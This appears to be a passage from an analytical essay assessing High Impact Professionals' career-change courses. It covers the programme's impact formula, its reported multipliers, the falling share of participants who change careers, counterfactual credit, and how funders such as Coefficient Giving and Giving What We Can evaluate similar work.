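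Ruth's third option was to found something. In *Announcing the IAP Entrepreneurship Track* (Friedrich, Wasteson Wallén and MacLean, 2026), HIP reported in May that former participants had founded 15 organisations, eight independently and seven after going through incubators. The breakdown by type lists eight nonprofits, three companies meant to do good directly, and seven started to donate the proceeds, which adds up to 18. The extra three may be the participants whom Charity Entrepreneurship had accepted but who had not yet started. The new founders' track adds a group of other aspiring founders, a facilitator who knows the work, and introductions to incubators and advisers.

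Fritz favours founding because a new organisation can do good that would not have happened otherwise. This argument is strongest for the independent founders. An incubator with far more applicants than places would often have found someone else to start a similar charity, in which case the founder it chose adds only the difference between the two charities. Founding is also risky. HIP took about two years to find a programme that worked, and Fritz thinks founders should be ready to close a charity that doesn't help anyone, even if they could keep raising money for it.

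### A return to AI safety

High Impact Professionals reported in its 2024 appeal that the participant who returned to AI safety after three years away had left to focus on meditation. During the course, they regained their motivation, worked out what they wanted to do, and started looking for work again. Their contract with Utah's Office of AI Policy was to forecast risks from AI and plan for different scenarios. They hoped the work would matter beyond Utah because they thought it might be the first conservative state to regulate AI, with others following. They later co-founded Eleos AI.

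The office had not previously planned to look into AI risk in this way. There was probably no other candidate for the job, so if the work was useful, its counterfactual impact could be large. The participant called HIP's support pivotal in clarifying their goals and restarting the search. This is good evidence that the course can restore motivation in someone already able to contribute, although they might have returned later without it.

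It is much weaker evidence about Ruth's chances in AI safety, because the participant already knew the field and probably still knew people in it. Six weeks of encouragement might persuade Ruth to apply, but she would still have to learn the field and find someone in it to vouch for her.

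## How does HIP measure its impact, and what do the figures show?

Suppose Ruth does get the job running operations at the malaria charity. HIP then estimates how much good will come of the move because of its help, and puts a dollar figure on it. High Impact Professionals makes such an estimate for every course participant who changes jobs and every hire it learns of through the Talent Directory. For each person, the calculation amounts to this:

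Impact = yearly value of the role × individual counterfactual × programme counterfactual × years counted

HIP set out the method in a memo for the 2025 Meta Coordination Forum, without defining the two counterfactual adjustments or giving typical values for them. On the usual meaning of the terms, the four parts are:

- **Yearly value of the role:** HIP's estimate, in dollars, of the good someone does in the post in a year.
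- **Individual counterfactual:** the share of that value that depends on having this person in the post instead of whoever would otherwise have filled it.
- **Programme counterfactual:** the share HIP can credit to its own help, since the person might have made the move without it.
- **Years counted:** 2.5 years, or the length of the contract if that is shorter. HIP counts nothing after that, to be conservative.

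Say HIP values Ruth's job at $200,000 a year. The charity had a decent runner-up, so only 30% of the value depends on Ruth. She was already thinking of leaving the supermarket, so HIP credits the course with 30% of her move. HIP's impact from her move is $200,000 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 2.5 = $45,000.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. It falls from $90,000 if the course deserves 60% of the credit to $15,000 if it deserves 10%. If both adjustments can vary from 10% to 60%, the result ranges from $5,000 to $180,000. The 30% adjustment for how much better the hire is than the runner-up has some support, because the leaders Rethink Priorities surveyed put that gap at about 31% of a senior hire's value. There is no similar evidence for the course's share of the credit.

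Ruth may also donate less on a charity salary. If she used to give $10,000 a year and can no longer afford to give anything, other charities lose $25,000 over 2.5 years. HIP would be responsible for 30% of that loss, or $7,500. Its memo lists no deduction for lost donations, though HIP may account for them in the individual adjustment.

HIP measures its other results more simply. It gives each volunteer project a token value. For directory hires, it also records time saved in recruitment and earlier start dates, though these usually add little. For pledges, it uses figures from Giving What We Can and checks them on that organisation's dashboard.

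HIP finds out who has moved by asking participants during the course, at their group's two follow-up meetings, in a survey after six months, and every six months after that.

### The yearly results

High Impact Professionals (HIP) counted 36 career transitions and 26 pledges in 2024, and estimated its impact at more than $1.8 million. For 2025, it reported more than 50 transitions, about 70 pledges and an impact of $2.5 million. It put its impact multiplier, the estimated impact divided by its costs, at 16.2.

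Dividing $2.5 million by 16.2 gives costs of about $154,000, or roughly $3,000 per transition. In its 2024 funding appeal, HIP had aimed for 35 transitions in 2025 on a budget of $136,000 and 50 on a budget of $191,000, so it reached the higher target for less than it had budgeted. It had also expected only 20 pledges.

High Impact Professionals has said that pledges make up about 10% of its impact. That leaves about $2.25 million from 50 career changes, or $45,000 each, so Ruth's hypothetical career change would be about average.

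The 10% can be checked against Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, which advises partners to credit themselves with $10,000 for each 10% Pledge they bring in and $2,000 for each Trial Pledge, up from $1,000. Of HIP's roughly 70 pledges in 2025, 18 were 10% Pledges. If the other 52 or so were all Trial Pledges, the pledges were worth $284,000 at the new Trial Pledge rate, or 11% of HIP's impact, and $232,000 at the old rate, or 9%.

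Pledges alone would give HIP a multiplier of 1.5 to 1.8, even if none of the career changes did any good. HIP also reports that, for the second year in a row, its pledges should bring high-impact organisations more money than HIP costs to run. But the pledge and career figures cover different periods, because Giving What We Can bases its estimates on lifetime donations, while HIP stops counting a job after 2.5 years.

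The multiplier was much lower in 2023, at 1.9. Charity Entrepreneurship's profile lists benefits of $130,000 for the course, 1.6 times its cost, and $92,000 for the directory, 2.7 times its cost. Together that is $222,000 of benefits for about $115,000. By 2025, costs had grown by about a third and estimated benefits had grown elevenfold.

The growth came from more transitions, not from HIP valuing each one more highly. The three or four transitions behind the 2023 estimate work out at $55,000 to $75,000 each.

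HIP also leaves its volunteer group leaders' time out of its costs. Adding $50,000 a year for that time would make the 2025 multiplier about 12.

### Is the course becoming less successful?

HIP publishes a new count of career changes whenever it advertises a round of the course. The first figure in the table comes from its proposal on Manifund.

| Date of count | Rounds finished | Participants | Moved into high-impact roles | Share |
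|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 2 | 49 | 16 | 33% |
| Late 2024 | 3 | 95 | 26 | 27% |
| April 2025 | 4 | 143 | 38 | 27% |
| September 2025 | 6 | 284 | 55 | 19% |
| February 2026 | 7 | 359 | 76 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 7 | 359 | 79 | 22% |
| September 2026 | 9 | 569 | 97 | 17% |

The share has halved since 2024, but the course may not have got worse, because each new round adds participants who have had little time to move. The September 2026 count includes 210 people from that year's first two rounds, the second of which ended only in late August. The share rose between February and May 2026, when HIP finished no new round.

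A fairer test compares participants who have had about the same time to move. Of the 38 people counted as having moved by April 2025, five came from the 2023 pilot and 33 from the roughly 124 people who took the course in 2024. About 27% of the 2024 participants had therefore moved about four months after that year's last round. The 2025 participants had had slightly longer by May 2026, but at most 41 of the 216 (19%) had moved, because earlier participants accounted for at least 38 of the 79 moves counted by then.

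The actual number for 2025 is probably about 31, or 14%. HIP reported in September 2025 that 43 of the 2024 participants had changed careers by then, and those 43 and the five from the pilot account for 48 of the 79. Lack of time therefore explains only part of the decline, because HIP took in far more people in 2025 but had about as many career changes at a similar point.

There are several possible reasons. HIP may have admitted weaker candidates as it grew, or jobs may have become harder to get. HIP may also have missed more career moves, since the same small team had many more people to follow up with. It planned to improve its contact with former participants in 2026, which should raise the 2025 figure if missing reports are the cause.

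High Impact Professionals cited more than 140 career changes when it advertised jobs in October 2026. That number covers all of HIP's work, including hires through the directory, so dividing it by the number of course participants would overstate the course's success rate.

### Would participants have moved anyway?

HIP doesn't compare its participants with similar people who didn't take the course. This matters because its participants are unusually likely to change careers even without it. They have applied to a course about doing so, most have already thought about how to do the most good, and HIP has picked the strongest applicants.

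If 15% of similar people moved without help, about 54 of the 79 in the May 2026 count would have moved anyway. HIP would have caused the other 25, giving a programme counterfactual of about 0.32. If 20% moved without help, the programme counterfactual would be 0.09.

A comparison group would let HIP measure this factor instead of estimating it person by person. Generation, a job-training charity whose learners are mostly unemployed when they join, compared its graduates' incomes in six countries with those of people with similar profiles who had not taken part. Its *Global Impact Report 2025* (2026) gives the return as three to seven times the cost. Such a comparison isn't conclusive, because people who sign up for training may be more determined than people with similar profiles who don't.

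HIP would find the comparison harder because it would have to judge the value of jobs as well as count them. But it has more suitable applicants than it has been able to accept, so it could choose at random among those it rates about equally and follow both the accepted and rejected applicants for a year. It would have to turn away some good applicants at random, and with a few dozen people in each group, it could detect only a large effect.

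In its memo, HIP calls measuring career changes a hard problem and invites other organisations to share their methods. For now, it uses the programme counterfactual, an adjustment made for each person. This can account for details that an average would miss, such as whether someone had already applied for the job before the course. But it still relies on HIP's judgement of its own importance and on the accounts of participants, who may overstate HIP's role out of gratitude.

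Credit is especially hard to assign when several organisations help the same person. Coefficient Giving reports that a staff member at 80,000 Hours recommended HIP's course to Simon Ling, the gastroenterologist who now runs High Impact Medicine. After the course he volunteered, most notably with Clear Solutions, and both Clear Solutions and HIP supported his application for the job. He might not have got it if any one of the three had not helped. If so, each could claim full credit for his move, and a donor who added up their reports would count it three times.

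The 2.5-year limit makes HIP's figures more cautious if Ruth stays at the charity for ten years, because it excludes three-quarters of her time there. But if she would have made the move a year later without the course, HIP caused only one year of her work. The limit is then generous, and HIP would have to reduce the programme counterfactual to allow for that.

### What counts as high-impact?

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gave $50 to HIP's 2024 proposal on Manifund. He found 16 moves out of 49 extremely impressive, but was unsure how much he would agree with HIP's definition of "high-impact" and asked what it meant. Nina Friedrich replied that she looked forward to discussing it with him, but gave no definition there.

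HIP has since specified which kinds of role count. Its *HIP is hiring a Director of Programs*, from July 2025, lists working at or founding a high-impact organisation, founding a company in order to donate the proceeds, and serving on the board of an impactful nonprofit. HIP doesn't explain there how it decides that an organisation is high-impact. A board seat can also add as much to the total as a full-time job.

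The range of outcomes HIP counts helps to explain its early success rate of 33%. When a reader of High Impact Professionals' *Fall 2024 Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* called that rate "amazingly high", HIP credited participants who push each other to do more, and an approach that includes paths with room for many people as well as selective ones. This approach is reasonable when EA organisations reject most applicants, but it means the rate is not comparable with that of a programme that counts only full-time jobs.

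The dollar estimates can correct for this, since HIP can assign a much lower yearly value to a board seat than to a directorship. But the estimates then depend on values HIP chooses itself, for work as different as fish welfare and AI policy. In its fundraising pilot, HIP assumed a year of direct work was worth between $100,000 and $1 million. With the same adjustments as before, Ruth's impact would range from $22,500 to $225,000.

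HIP's overall result would hold up even if HIP had substantially overestimated the value of the roles. If every role were worth half of what HIP assumed, the 2025 multiplier would fall from 16.2 to about 9. If every role were worth a tenth, the multiplier would be about 3, and pledges would make up more than half of the total.

The counts depend largely on what participants report. People who have moved may be more likely to answer a survey than people who have given up, and an accepted offer can fall through. But HIP probably also misses some directory hires. In its 2025 review, HIP removed a small number of transitions that had not worked out, which made its record look slightly worse and suggests that it uses the later follow-ups to check earlier claims.

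### What funders have found

Giving What We Can evaluated its own work for 2025 and found a multiplier of 7, from $16 million in value for effective charities at a cost of $2.3 million. The two organizations' multipliers measure largely different things, so HIP's higher multiplier doesn't make it more than twice as effective. Giving What We Can estimated donations, and could draw on its members' records of more than $80 million in donations a year, while about 90% of HIP's total is the estimated value of people's work.

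Giving What We Can's evaluation also shows how much careful adjustment can lower an impact estimate. The organization expects a new 10% pledger to donate about $100,000 over a lifetime, but credits its own work with only $15,000 of that. It also found that people abandon the 10% Pledge faster than it had thought. It has published its full working sheet, and warns that its multiplier is an average of past results and may not hold for additional spending. The same caution applies to HIP, which now plans to spend much more.

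Coefficient Giving is better placed to judge HIP, because it funds many career programmes and can compare them. In January 2025 it gave HIP a two-year grant of $251,110, following earlier support in March 2023. The grant comes to about $126,000 a year, or four-fifths of HIP's implied costs for 2025. A second grant suggests that Coefficient Giving was satisfied with the first, but its public record of the grant describes HIP's programmes without assessing their results.

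Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) reported that the funder's career grantees as a group had exceeded expectations in 2025, including on career changes and 10% Pledges. It gave no separate result for HIP, and listed how much to value different types of career change among its open questions.

Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), published that August, covers a new round of career grants worth about $13 million across 28 organisations. It doesn't name HIP as a recipient, but its published list is partial. HIP already had funding when the round opened, and according to Coefficient Giving's *RFP on Effective Careers*, the funder reviews existing organisations on renewable grants separately, though they could apply for extra money. The review therefore offers no visible check on HIP's figures.

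Coefficient Giving expects the new grants to create about $5,500 of social benefit per dollar, and calls its estimates early and uncertain. This figure is not directly comparable with HIP's 16.2, because social benefit measures what people gain, whereas HIP adds the value of roles to money for charities. A dollar given to a very effective charity can produce far more than a dollar of social benefit.

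The new grants could also reduce HIP's counterfactual impact. Several recipients, including Escape the City and Pivot to Good, help mid-career and senior people find high-impact work, so someone who doesn't get a place on HIP's course will have more alternatives.

Coefficient Giving compared the career-advice programmes in the funding round by how many high-impact transitions each could produce for its budget. HIP would do well on that measure, at about $3,000 per transition. But a programme can score better by counting transitions generously, and Coefficient Giving found that applicants varied widely in how they monitored their results. It is considering a project to set clearer standards, which would make HIP's figures easier to compare with those of similar programmes.
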